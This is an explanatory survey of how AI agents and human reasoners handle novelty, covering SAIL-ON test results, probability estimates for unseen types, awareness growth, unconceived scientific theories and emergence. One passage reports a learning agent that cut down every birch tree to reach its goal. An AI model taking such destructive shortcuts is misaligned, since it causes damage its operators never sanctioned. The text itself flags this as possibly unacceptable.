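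The agent can also add new objects and characters to its knowledge before anything goes wrong. In one example, an unknown "supplier" appears, and the agent tries the actions that work with characters it already knows. It discovers that the supplier will trade a finished pogo stick for the usual ingredients. Trading is no better than crafting, so the agent keeps its original plan, but the planner can use the trade if crafting later fails.

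A delivery robot with this design could detect the revolving door even though its sensor returns "open". It would predict that driving forward leads to the next corridor, then find itself still in the old one.

### When is a situation new?

Researchers working on such systems needed to agree on what counts as novelty. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, define it by distance from experience. Let E be the set of world states that an agent has experienced so far. A state w is new if

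min over e in E of D(e, w) > δ

where D measures how much two states differ for the purposes of the task, and δ is a threshold. For the office building, D could be the number of doors in a different position. If the robot has experienced only the states with all doors open and all doors shut, a state with doors 2, 5 and 9 shut is at a distance of 3 from the nearest one. It is new if the threshold is 2 but not if the threshold is 3.

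Researchers choose the measure and the threshold, and the group accepts that any task allows infinitely many theories of novelty. In general, only an observer with access to the full state of the world and the agent's whole history can decide whether a state is new. The observer also needs a measure that covers that state. For example, a measure that counts how many doors are in different positions gives no distance for a revolving door until somebody extends it. The definition therefore helps researchers design tests, since they know what they have changed, but it does not give the robot a way to describe something new.

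Boult and colleagues distinguish novelty in the world, in the agent's observations, and in the agent's internal state. If a robot encounters a revolving door, which is new in its world, but its sensor returns the familiar "open", the novelty is imperceptible. A camera glitch can make a familiar corridor look new, which they call faux novelty. If the camera shows something unusual but the robot classifies it as an ordinary door, the novelty is ignored. Novelty is unanimous when it is present in the world, the observations and the internal state.

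The group also measures how much a novelty harms performance, using regret, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best possible action. They tested this on a standard problem in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They changed the physics but left the program's internal model as it was. Over a wide range of values, changing gravity or the pole's length did not affect how well the program balanced the pole, even though its predictions were wrong. A sideways force on the cart did reduce performance, because it changed which way the program should push. A system that investigates every wrong prediction could therefore waste a lot of time on changes that don't affect its performance.

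### SAIL-ON

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded much of this work through SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme it announced in 2019. Some teams built test worlds and devised changes to them, while others built agents without knowing what many of those changes would be. The programme arranged the changes in a hierarchy that starts with objects, agents and their actions, continues with relations and interactions between things, and ends with the whole environment, other agents' goals, and events that nobody causes deliberately.

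*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) tests the last step of the cycle, in which the agent learns a replacement for a failed action. The test used a 12 × 12 grid version of the pogo-stick task. In the hardest scenario, rubber came only from a new kind of tree, and the agent had to stand one square away and place the tap in between. The learner received 1,000 points for reaching a state from which the planner could finish the job. It lost 350 points if it got the desired effect in a way that made the job impossible to finish, and one point for every other step.

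The best version learned this in about 28,500 steps and then succeeded in 95% of trials. Two comparison agents, which had learned the original task by reinforcement learning and kept training in the changed world, never found a reliable solution. In another scenario, the crafting table was on fire and the agent had to fetch water. *RAPid-Learn*'s fastest version adapted in about 4,400 steps, compared with 167,000 and 790,000 for the comparison agents. Keeping the old plan and relearning only the broken step evidently saves a lot of practice. Even so, at one step per second, 28,500 steps would take a physical robot almost eight hours, and somebody would have to reset the room after each failed attempt.

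In *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, Thai, Shen and colleagues (2023) describe an agent they built for Monopoly. If a player with 500 dollars pays the 50-dollar fine to leave jail, the agent predicts that the player will have 450 dollars left. If it observes 477 instead, it treats the fine as unknown, considers every value from 1 to 500, and eliminates those that contradict the observation. Only 23 remains, so the agent changes the fine to 23 dollars and uses that value in its planning.

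An outside team tested this agent on more than 60 changes kept secret from the developers, in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. The changes were of three kinds, each at three levels of difficulty. The agent detected every change in eight of the nine groups and 80% in the ninth, without any false alarms. It missed some changes because they affected only moves it never made. For example, a new rule about building on the green properties makes no difference to a player who never owns all of them.

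In the developers' own tests, the agent won 82% to 90% of games after a change, depending on the kind of change. Without its novelty-handling part, the agent still won 68% to 76%. Adapting helped, but many of the changes can't have mattered much if an agent that didn't adapt to them won most of its games.

The agent that Goel and colleagues built for the pogo-stick task was tested more broadly, on 288 changes in ten categories. Each tournament had 50 rounds, and the change appeared after the first 5 to 20. The next table gives results for the basic version, which had no reinforcement learning. "Detected" is the percentage of tournaments in which the agent reported a change only after one had happened. "Completed" is the percentage of rounds after the change in which it made the pogo stick.

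| Category | Example of a change | Detected | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A fence blocks access to trees | 95.9% | 82.9% |
| Attribute | Birch trees yield no rubber | 86.7% | 58.5% |
| Representation | Item names are partly scrambled | 85.0% | 66.7% |
| Actor | A thief steals the agent's items | 92.3% | 52.6% |
| Action | A rival trades items instead of the traders | 61.1% | 94.4% |
| Relation | Traders appear in different areas | 96.3% | 48.4% |
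| Interaction | Traders are sometimes busy | 64.2% | 65.4% |
| Environment | Wind alters the agent's movement | 92.2% | 41.1% |
| Goal | A rival seeks different resources | 70.0% | 81.2% |
| Event | Trees rot and regrow | 77.3% | 48.8% |

How often the agent detected changes was a poor guide to how well it coped with them. It missed many changes in other characters' actions but nearly always completed its task, because those changes rarely interfered with it. When the environment changed, the agent usually detected it but failed more than half the time.

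Across all categories, the basic agent completed 64.4% of rounds after a change, and adding reinforcement learning raised this to 66.6%. The researchers ran each version only once because of the computing required, so the difference may be due to chance. When they also added a component that predicts other characters' behaviour, detection improved but completion fell to 61.9%. They think the learner's experiments changed how the other characters behaved, and that the new component then reported these changes as further novelties for the agent to investigate.

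Some of the successes depended on luck. In one scenario, the agent could get rubber only by breaking the tree tap. To save time, its search for alternatives skipped actions involving two objects, such as a tap and a tree, so it usually gave up. But occasionally a rival cut down the tree with the tap on it. The agent then broke the tap to move it to another tree, unexpectedly received rubber, and recorded the new effect. In another scenario, where birch trees gave no rubber, the learning version cut down every birch, leaving the planner only oaks to choose from. This solved the problem, but a similar solution might be unacceptable elsewhere, for example if a delivery robot removed every door it couldn't use.

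All these agents relied on action descriptions that people had written. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (2025), Warrier and colleagues tested more general systems. They let 517 people and three leading AI models explore small grid worlds freely, then gave them related tasks, including detecting a change in a world's rules. The people did better than the models. Newer models have learned to explore the ARC-AGI-3 games efficiently, but those games have fixed rules, so they do not test whether a system can detect when its knowledge is out of date.

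### Novelties made by editing a program

Someone made every change in the SAIL-ON experiments by editing a program. The new jail fine is only a new value of a quantity already on the agent's list. *RAPid-Learn* adds new objects and actions, but the software gave the agent the new actions, and the agent's sensor already had a separate reading for every object that might ever appear, including the rubber tree before there were any. The rubber tree was therefore outside the agent's experience but inside its hypothesis space, like the office door that the caretaker had always kept locked.

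Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their agent cannot handle new concepts or new basic categories, and they do not consider agents that can extend their own means of representation. The agent also received ready-made descriptions of its surroundings, so it never had to recognise a thief from an image. Boult and colleagues argue that any procedure for generating novelties must be incomplete, because everything it can produce forms a closed world.

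Defenders can answer that only the people who wrote the procedure knew which changes were possible. The changes were new to both the Monopoly agent and its developers, as Chollet requires for tests of generalisation. The pogo-stick results support this answer less well, because the agent's developers knew 216 of the 288 changes while building it, and the overall scores combine the known and unknown changes.

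In *RAPid-Learn*, the agent also learned to combine movements it already had into a sequence that put it one square away from a tree, although its planner had no term for that position. The experiments are good evidence that a system can repair its knowledge after a change of a familiar type, and they hint that learning can fill gaps in its vocabulary. None of them required the system to form a new basic category, as a revolving door might.

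### How much the agent must already know

Even a system that detects a novelty needs considerable knowledge to respond sensibly. In *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021) imagine a robot that greets hotel guests by name. When it meets a guest it doesn't know, it should ask for their name, take pictures and learn to recognise them. But first it has to determine that the new thing is a person and not a dog, and a guest and not a police officer. The researchers suggest checking for luggage, which works only if the robot can already recognise luggage and connects it with guests. They conclude that an agent needs a rich model of the world before it can describe a novelty usefully.

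This brings back Lenat's argument that a program has to know a lot before it can learn much. But the fourth view is still not redundant, because the knowledge required is general. The greeting robot needs to know about people and luggage, but not about this particular guest.

Liu and colleagues also suggest what a system can do when it cannot describe what it has found. The hotel robot can call a member of staff, and a self-driving car can slow down. The car might ask its passenger about a black patch on the road and learn that it is tar, or follow a car in front that drives over the patch safely. The group describes a working system of this kind, which takes spoken or typed commands. When it fails to understand "turn off the light in the kitchen", it asks the user to choose between switching the light off and switching it on, and learns the new phrase from the answer.

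These fallbacks let a system cope with more situations than it can describe, but somebody has to choose them in advance. Slowing down is usually a safe response to an unknown object on the road, though not on a railway crossing. Asking for help works only if somebody who knows more than the system is available, and the group warns that too many questions will annoy people.

### Can a system learn to detect the unfamiliar?

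The third objection is mathematical. Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied detectors that train only on familiar cases and must then identify unfamiliar ones. They call the problem learnable if, given enough data, some method can get arbitrarily close to the best available detector for any distributions of familiar and unfamiliar cases. They proved that no method can do this in general.

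The difficulty is clearest when familiar and unfamiliar cases can look the same. Suppose half of all ordinary doors give the reading "open", and so does every door of a new kind. If 10% of the doors the robot will meet are of the new kind, the best rule is to treat "open" as familiar, which is wrong 10% of the time. If 90% are of the new kind, the best rule is to report every "open" as new, which is wrong only for the ordinary doors that read "open", or 5% of the time. Because the robot trained only on ordinary doors, its data are the same in both cases, and more such data would not help it choose between the rules.

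The group proved a similar result for some situations in which familiar and unfamiliar cases never look alike, if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the detector's flexibility is limited. But they also found that the problem is learnable under some conditions, such as when the range of possible distributions is suitably restricted. Like the no-free-lunch theorems, their result rules out a detector that works everywhere, but not one that works well in an office building, if the designer's assumptions about offices are right.

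The assumptions can fail in practice. Goel and colleagues trained a network to reproduce images of the normal pogo-stick world, and treated a poor reproduction as a sign of novelty. They set the alarm threshold using changes they knew about, so that 95% of alarms were correct. When an outside team supplied the changes, only 85% of alarms were correct, and the network raised an alarm in about 30% of normal rounds.

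A better reply is that an agent can act and compare the result with its prediction, instead of relying on how things look. Fang's theorems concern detectors that judge an input before anything else happens. In the full pogo-stick test, the agent that relied on images raised a false alarm in 34.1% of tournaments, compared with 3.2% for the one that checked its predictions. The second agent had an advantage because it received exact descriptions of the world, but failed predictions also reveal novelties that look ordinary.

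This method works only if the agent survives the failed prediction. The agent in *RAPid-Learn* could start again after each mistake, but Goel and colleagues warn that an exploring agent may destroy every route to its goal when actions are irreversible. A robot can discover that a revolving door is not an ordinary door by bumping into it gently. At a paternoster shaft, it has to recognise the danger before it moves, which requires either prior knowledge of shafts or the kind of detector whose limits Fang and colleagues proved.

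## Can we reason about possibilities nobody has thought of?

A robot that has no information about paternosters cannot watch out for them. It might still know that about one in eight of the obstacles it meets will be of a new kind, and drive more slowly as a result. Mathematicians have been estimating the chance of meeting something new since 1838, but whether anyone can have such knowledge is disputed. Witt and Kauffman hold that probabilities require a list of outcomes, and a possibility nobody has thought of is not on any list. Devereaux and Koppl (2024), in *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems*, write that such possibilities "cannot enter within any estimation".

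### A ball for the unknown

In that year the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan adapted a rule of Laplace's for predicting outcomes of known types. Suppose there are t types, and type j has turned up n_j times in N observations. Laplace's rule gives it a probability of (n_j + 1)/(N + t) of turning up next. These probabilities add up to 1, which leaves nothing for an unlisted type. De Morgan added 1 to the denominator:

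P(next is type j) = (n_j + 1)/(N + t + 1)

P(next is a new type) = 1/(N + t + 1)

Zabell's *Predicting the Unpredictable* explains the rule with an urn. Suppose the delivery robot's makers listed ten kinds of obstacle, such as chairs, bins and people. The urn starts with ten balls of different colours, one for each kind, and a black ball called the mutator. Each draw stands for an encounter with an obstacle. A coloured ball goes back with another of the same colour, so each encounter with a kind makes that kind more likely to come up next. The black ball goes back with a ball of a new colour, which stands for a kind nobody had listed. After 100 draws the urn holds 111 balls, one of them black, so the chance that the next obstacle is of a new kind is 1/111, or about 0.9%. A listed kind that the robot has met 30 times has a chance of 31/111, or about 28%.

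De Morgan gave no clear justification for the rule. Zabell found one in the work of the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman, who had developed it for another purpose. Someone who has never thought of robot dogs can't give a probability to "the fourth obstacle will be a robot dog", but can give one to "the first and third obstacles will be of the same kind, and the second and fourth will each be of a kind not met before", because this pattern doesn't name any kinds.

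Suppose the urn starts with only the black ball. The first obstacle is certain to be new. The second is new with probability 1/2, the third matches the first with probability 1/3, and the fourth is new with probability 1/4, so the whole pattern has probability 1/24. If the first two obstacles match and the next two are new, the probability is again 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/24. The order doesn't affect the probability, a property statisticians call exchangeability. Zabell shows that De Morgan's rule follows from a standard prior over such patterns, meant for someone who knows nothing about the types.

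That prior leaves the weight of the black ball open. If it counts as θ balls instead of one, the chance of a new type becomes θ/(N + t + θ). With a weight of 15, the robot's chance of meeting a new kind of obstacle would be 15/125, or 12%. If we know nothing about the types, we have no reason to prefer a weight of 1 to a weight of 15.

### Types seen only once

We can use the robot's record to help settle this. Suppose its 100 obstacles were of 24 kinds, 12 of which turned up only once. Then at least 14 kinds were missing from the makers' list, but De Morgan's urn would produce an average of only two or three new kinds in 100 draws. So a 0.9% chance that the next obstacle is of a new kind seems far too low.

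Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a better estimate while breaking codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new type is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. For the robot, this is 12/100, or 12%. The estimate makes sense because if we remove each of the 100 observations in turn and treat it as the next one, exactly 12 will be of a type that the other 99 don't include.

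The two estimates differ because De Morgan's rule uses only the number of observations and the number of types listed beforehand, so it gives 0.9% however varied the obstacles were. The Good–Turing estimate ignores the list and uses how varied the recorded obstacles were. Its weakness in small samples is that it assigns zero probability to a new type if every type observed has appeared at least twice.

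Favaro, Nipoti and Teh (2014), in *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics*, compare it with a more flexible Bayesian rule. After n observations of k different types, the rule gives a new type a probability of

(θ + σk)/(θ + n)

where σ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far past novelties raise the expectation of more. With θ = 1 and σ = 1/2, the robot's 24 kinds give 13/101, or about 13%. With σ = 0, past novelties don't matter, and the formula becomes De Morgan's rule for someone who starts without a list. Favaro and colleagues proved that the flexible rule and a smoothed form of the Good–Turing estimate agree in large samples, because a proportion σ of the types will then have turned up exactly once. Cerquetti (2019), in *Exact Good-Turing characterization of the two-parameter Poisson-Dirichlet superpopulation model*, showed that under this prior Good's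 exact formula, which uses expected counts instead of observed ones, gives the same answer as the Bayesian rule for samples of any size.

All these methods assume that the next observation comes from the same source as the earlier ones. The robot's 12% applies to the next obstacle in the same office building and may be badly wrong in a hospital. Even when the source stays the same, the estimates are reliable only a short way ahead. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times, and so on. The statistician Ronald Fisher estimated that another two years would bring 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + …, or about 75 new species. Good and Toulmin worked out the general theory of such sums in *The Number of New Species, and the Increase in Population Coverage*. They found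 that the error usually becomes very large once the enlarged sample is more than twice the size of the original, which for Corbet would mean forecasting more than about two years ahead. Mathematical adjustments can help up to about five times the original size.

Somebody also has to decide which observations are of the same kind. If the robot logs the revolving door as "open", it won't record a new kind, and its estimate will be too low. If it counts every chair as a separate kind, almost everything will be new. According to Zabell, Carnap saw that a relation such as "belongs to the same species as" could extend his logic of induction to unknown types, but he put the work off because it would have been too complicated.

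Within these limits, Devereaux and Koppl's claim is too strong. People can't estimate the chance of a particular thing they have never thought of, but they can sometimes estimate the combined chance of all such things quite well. A combined chance of 12% is a good reason to drive slowly or keep a staff member on call, but it doesn't help the robot decide whether to prepare for a robot dog or a hole in the floor.

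### Novelties that lead to others

In De Morgan's urn, drawing a new colour does not make further new colours more likely. But on Kauffman's account, the swim bladder made another novelty possible, because it gave a worm somewhere to live. Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, built an urn in which one novelty makes others possible. It starts with balls of different colours. Each ball drawn goes back with ρ extra balls of the same colour. If that colour has never been drawn before, ν + 1 balls of colours not yet in the urn go in as well. The balls in the urn represent what is currently possible, and the sequence of draws represents what has happened.

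*Dynamics on expanding spaces* (Loreto, Servedio and colleagues, 2017) compares how quickly new colours appear in the two kinds of urn. In the urn with a black ball, the number of colours drawn grows with the logarithm of the number of draws. If that urn starts with only a black ball of weight 1, a million draws produce about 14 colours. In the newer urn, the number of colours after t draws grows roughly as t^(ν/ρ) if ν is smaller than ρ. With ν = 1 and ρ = 2, this is the square root of t, so a million draws produce something like 1,000 colours.

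Records of human activity look more like the newer urn. In a large collection of English books, the number of different words grows roughly as the 0.45th power of the number of words read. For the labels people attached to web pages on the bookmarking site del.icio.us, the power is 0.78. Tria and colleagues found similar curves for Wikipedia edits and for songs played on the music site Last.fm.

The researchers also looked for signs that one novelty leads to another, as when a listener who discovers a song tries others by the same artist. On Last.fm, songs by the same artist were clustered more closely in time than in shuffled data. A version of the urn that favours colours related to the last one drawn reproduced this clustering.

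Santoro, Petri and Tria (2025), in *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties*, tried a harder test. They fitted an urn model to the growth in the number of different items, then used it to predict the lengths of runs with no new items. The predictions matched data from Twitter and the programming site GitHub closely and were slightly off for Last.fm. For Wikipedia and the collection of books, the model predicted too few long runs. They could reproduce the long runs by linking separate urns in sequence, one for each page or book, but this did not explain the pattern of short runs in the books.

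The tests provide less evidence about new possibilities than they seem to. Most of the novelties were new only to a particular reader, listener or record. Loreto and colleagues point out that writers very seldom invent words and mostly choose from an existing vocabulary. Random draws from a fixed vocabulary can also produce the same growth curve, if word frequencies follow a suitable pattern.

*Damping effect in innovation processes* (2021) notes that sequences from the newer urn are not exchangeable in general, meaning that their probability can depend on the order of observations, so Zabell's justification does not cover them. But Santoro and colleagues mainly used a variant that is exchangeable and equivalent to the flexible rule that Favaro and colleagues studied. That rule also describes random sampling from a fixed population with infinitely many types. An urn whose contents grow and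 a fixed population can therefore produce the same statistics, so a good fit does not show that the possibilities have grown.

The urn model also predicts only how often novelties appear and how they cluster, not what they will be, because its new colours are only labels. Tria and colleagues treat the way people come up with new things as a "black box", and Loreto and colleagues accept that nobody knows what the space of adjacent possibilities looks like.

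### When a new possibility comes to mind

Philosophers and economists call it awareness growth when a reasoner considers a possibility for the first time. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this, because it only moves probability between possibilities the reasoner already considers.

According to Devereaux and Koppl, economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that everyone has the same complete list of possible states of the world. Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that in such models two people who start with the same prior and know each other's conclusions cannot continue to disagree. Devereaux and Koppl drop the complete list and let each person reason from their own theory, which they may have to replace. In their approach, two people can knowingly disagree without either being irrational, and searches that are random or guided by taste can produce as much knowledge as logical ones.

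In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for awareness growth called reverse Bayesianism. When a new possibility appears, the probabilities of the old ones should shrink in proportion, so that the ratios between them stay the same. Suppose a parcel is missing, and the dispatcher thinks there is a 0.6 probability that it is on the wrong floor and a 0.4 probability that it is still in the van. A colleague then suggests something the dispatcher had not considered, that a neighbouring firm took it in. If the dispatcher gives this a probability of 0.1, the other two fall to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If the firm turns out not to have the parcel, Bayes' rule restores 0.6 and 0.4, which is why the rule is called reverse Bayesianism.

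Karni and Vierø derived the rule from assumptions about consistent choice, roughly that discovering a new possibility should not change how someone chooses between bets that concern only the old ones. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, so the 0.1 has to come from somewhere else.

The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson argue that the ratios sometimes ought to change. In one example, someone sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner claimed to be working late. They become convinced that the two are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Then someone else suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. This would explain both the visit and the lie, so an affair should now seem less likely relative to friendship.

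Their other example adds no new outcome. A moviegoer is wondering whether a cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, in French or German, and then realises the difficulty of the dialogue will also matter to them. The cinema's owner probably prefers simple dialogue, which the moviegoer associates with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely.

Anna Mahtani's counterexample shows that the rule can contradict itself if it applies to every old proposition. A guest in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord hears singing from the shower, and gives each of them a 0.5 probability of being the singer. As far as the guest knows, Bob is the only tenant, so "a tenant is singing" also has a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to the guest that there might be another tenant. The rule requires both "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" to remain as likely as "the landlord is singing", which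 is possible only if the other tenant has no chance of being the singer. A sensible guest might settle on 0.4 for Bob, 0.4 for the landlord and 0.2 for the other tenant, which raises the probability that a tenant is singing to 0.6.

Defenders can reply that the rule should apply only to the most specific possibilities, such as Bob, and not to categories such as "a tenant". Mahtani offers a second example against this reply. Someone is about to see a fair coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so "tails" and "lion" both have a probability of 0.5. If the person then realises that some coins show Stonehenge instead, they should keep "tails" at 0.5 and lower "lion". Here the broader category, "tails", keeps its ratio to heads. The logical relations are the same as in the flat example, so logic alone cannot determine which ratios to preserve.

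Another reply divides the change into two steps. In the cinema example, the person first adds the new distinction, keeping the old ratios, and then takes account of what they know about the owner. Only the second step changes the ratios, and it is ordinary learning. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the steps can be separated, since thinking of the new distinction is what makes the owner's taste relevant. Their objection seems right about how people think, but a programmer could still build a machine that takes the two steps separately. The rule is a reasonable default when a new possibility has no bearing on the old ones, but the reasoner must already know something about the new possibility to tell whether that is the case.

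### "Something else"

A reasoner could also prepare by reserving some probability for "none of the above", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. The dispatcher might have started with 0.54 for the wrong floor, 0.36 for the van and 0.1 for "something else". The probability of the colleague's suggestion would then come out of the catch-all. Chloé de Canson defends a related view, that awareness growth always divides possibilities the reasoner already had. If she is right, ordinary probability theory needs no new rule to handle it.

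The difficulty comes with the next piece of evidence. Suppose the parcel's tracker reports that it is on the roof, which would happen 1% of the time if the parcel were on the wrong floor and 1% of the time if it were in the van. To apply Bayes' rule, the dispatcher also needs the probability c of that report if "something else" is true. The new probability of "something else" is

0.1c/(0.009 + 0.1c)

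This is zero if c is 0, about 53% if c is 0.1, and about 92% if c is 1. We can't calculate c, because it is an average over explanations that nobody has formulated. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that finding such a number for a scientific theory would require predicting the future history of science. The catch-all therefore gives no definite prediction, and it matters most when the known hypotheses all fit the evidence badly.

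Salmon proposed comparing only the hypotheses that somebody has stated. The wrong floor is still one and a half times as likely as the van, whatever c is. The dispatcher can use this comparison to choose where to look first, but not to judge whether either place is worth searching. The mixture of every computable hypothesis would replace the catch-all with a complete list, but no one can compute the mixture.

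A designer can get around the problem by choosing what the catch-all hypothesis, "something else", predicts. Suppose the robot's sensors can return 20 different readings, and "something else" gives each a probability of 5%. If the robot's other hypotheses give three successive readings a probability of only 1% each, the catch-all gains on them by a factor of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. Its probability rises from 10% to about 93%, and the robot can stop and call for help. This alarm is useful, but the catch-all is now one more definite hypothesis, that the readings are random. The alarm would therefore miss an unforeseen object that produces familiar readings, such as a revolving door that the sensors read as "open".

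John Earman pointed out another problem with the catch-all. If each new theory takes its probability from the catch-all, later theories will have less and less to start with. If each takes half of what is left, a catch-all of 0.1 falls to about 0.0001 after ten new theories. Someone who has been surprised ten times would then think another surprise much less likely than at the start. By the Good–Turing estimate, however, a record full of novelties is a reason to expect more. A reasoner would do better to base the catch-all's probability on its record of past surprises, as far as it has one.

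### Theories nobody had conceived

Scientists have a long record of failing to think of serious alternatives to their theories. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher P. Kyle Stanford uses this record to argue that today's scientists have probably done the same with some of their most successful theories.

Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they considered. Newton thought light consisted of particles, and others thought it was a wave. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, as the wave theory predicted and Newton's did not. The physicist Pierre Duhem later objected that this refuted one theory without proving the other, because light might be something else. The quantum theory of light, which physicists developed in the twentieth century, fits neither description.

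Stanford's main cases come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might be alike because the same inherited material had shaped both. Francis Galton developed that idea in the 1870s, after he transfused blood between rabbits and found no sign of Darwin's particles. August Weismann later held that the hereditary material is divided up as an embryo grows, so that each type of cell keeps only the part it needs. Stanford thinks Weismann overlooked the possibility that cells keep the whole set and use different parts of it, which is roughly what biologists believe now.

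Stanford argues against trusting current theories on the grounds that able scientists with good evidence repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence also supported. He sees no reason to believe that their successors are much better at thinking of them. An older argument against trusting current theories is based on the many successful theories of the past that turned out to be false.

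Some critics answer that later theories often keep the best parts of earlier ones. Physicists abandoned the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light waves, but kept Augustin-Jean Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects. An unconceived theory might therefore leave much of today's knowledge intact. Stanford replies that people can identify the lasting parts only in hindsight. Many nineteenth-century physicists considered the ether one of the most secure parts of their theory of light. Stanford's reply is strong if the aim is to know which current beliefs to rely on, but it allows that many of them will survive.

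Other critics deny that the past is a good guide. Ludwig Fahrbach estimates that at least 80% of all scientific work has taken place since 1950, and says that the most successful theories have been stable throughout that time. Michael Devitt argues that scientific methods have improved, so scientists may now be better at finding alternatives. Stanford answers that peer review, professional careers and dependence on large grants may have made scientists less willing to explore radical ideas. Stability is not conclusive, since Newton's mechanics lasted more than two centuries before Einstein replaced it. As in the case of the robot's move to a hospital, the dispute is about whether the next case comes from the same source as the earlier ones.

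Aaron Novick and Raphael Scholl challenge Stanford's cases. Darwin called his theory of heredity a "provisional hypothesis", and they argue that biologists have long wanted independent evidence that a proposed cause exists and can produce the effect. Oswald Avery's group provided such evidence in 1944 by using purified DNA to change one type of bacterium into another. Stanford accepts that some conclusions, such as that fossils are the remains of living things, rest on more than eliminating rival explanations. His argument is therefore strongest where scientists choose the best available explanation of something they cannot test more directly.

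Stanford also chose his cases because they show the failure he is interested in. They are not a random sample of theories, so they cannot be used to estimate a rate of surprise, as Corbet's butterflies were. They do show that a list can seem complete to well-informed people and still lack the right answer. In each case, later scientists thought of the missing alternative, sometimes within a few years, and usually with the help of experiments that the earlier theory had prompted.

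## Can emergent outcomes be predicted?

The scientists in Stanford's cases had not thought of a possibility they needed. But a forecaster can know every possibility, and the exact rules that lead from one to the next, and still be unable to tell which will occur. This often happens with emergent outcomes, which result from many interacting parts. Writers disagree about whether complete knowledge of the parts is enough to predict what the whole will do.

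### Five cells

The usual example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, including diagonal ones, and all cells update at the same time. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.

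Some patterns are easy to predict. In a row of three living cells, each end cell has one living neighbour and dies. The middle cell has two and survives, and the dead cells directly above and below it have three and come alive. The row becomes a column, which turns back into a row at the next step. The pattern is a row after every even number of steps, so it will be a row after a million steps.

The R pentomino is a column of three living cells with one more to the right of the top cell and one to the left of the middle cell. The middle cell has four living neighbours, so it dies. Two dead cells come alive, which leaves six living cells. The pattern then spreads irregularly and throws off gliders, groups of five cells that move diagonally across the grid. After 1,103 steps it settles into 116 living cells, in groups that stay still, flip back and forth or glide away.

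Bedau (1997) writes in *Weak Emergence* that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it would settle is to run it. He calls an outcome weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules and starting conditions, but only by simulating the steps one after another. He means this as a claim about which derivations exist, not about what people know, so even Laplace's all-knowing intellect would have to run the simulation, though it could do so faster than we can.

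*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection that the definition describes only a limit on our knowledge. The objection has some force for the R pentomino, because not having found a shortcut doesn't prove that none exists. The objection is weaker for the Game of Life as a whole. Conway proved that gliders and other patterns can form a computer able to run any program. Since no general procedure can determine which programs will finish, none can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle.

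### Looking for a shortcut

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if predicting it takes almost as many steps of computation as the system itself takes. He argues that such systems must exist. A system that can carry out any computation can imitate any machine built to predict it, so a machine that could always predict the system in substantially fewer steps would also have to outrun itself. He also conjectures that irreducibility is common in nature, which is much harder to establish. According to *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), the concept still lacked a robust formal definition.

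Irreducibility doesn't rule out forecasts, because a simulation can run faster than the thing it simulates. If the R pentomino changed once a day, it would take about three years to settle, but a laptop could compute the outcome on the first morning. Some programs also store the results for blocks of cells, which lets them skip enormous numbers of steps when a pattern is repetitive. But these simulations need the exact rules and starting position, and the delivery robot has neither for the people in its building.

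A forecaster can also try to predict a system in less detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld studied the 256 simplest systems of this kind, in which cells form a single row and each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They tried to replace groups of cells with single larger cells that follow a rule of their own, and succeeded for 240 of the systems.

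One of these, rule 146, produces patterns that look random. The physicists divided the row into groups of three cells and counted a group as alive only if all three cells were. The groups follow a very simple rule: a group stays alive only if it and both its neighbours were alive. This works because any solid run of living cells loses one cell at each end at every step, and no new run of three can form. A run of 30 cells therefore shrinks to 10 after ten steps, whatever is happening around it.

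*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) concludes from examples like this that irreducibility reflects our failure to find the right variables. The motions of air molecules are too complicated to follow, but a short equation links the air's pressure, volume and temperature. The paper's conclusion seems too strong, because the shortcut for rule 146 is little help in predicting the state of a particular cell. Also, Israeli and Goldenfeld's result for rule 110, the only one of the 256 systems they knew to be irreducible, was disappointing. They found a predictable larger-scale version of it, but everything in that version dies after one step.

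Another shortcut uses statistics. One can fill many grids at random and count how many produce a glider within 100 steps. Bedau points out that this gives a reliable law of the form "a random grid produces a glider with probability k", although in most cases the only way to find out whether a particular grid will produce one is to run it.

### Strong emergence and new possibilities

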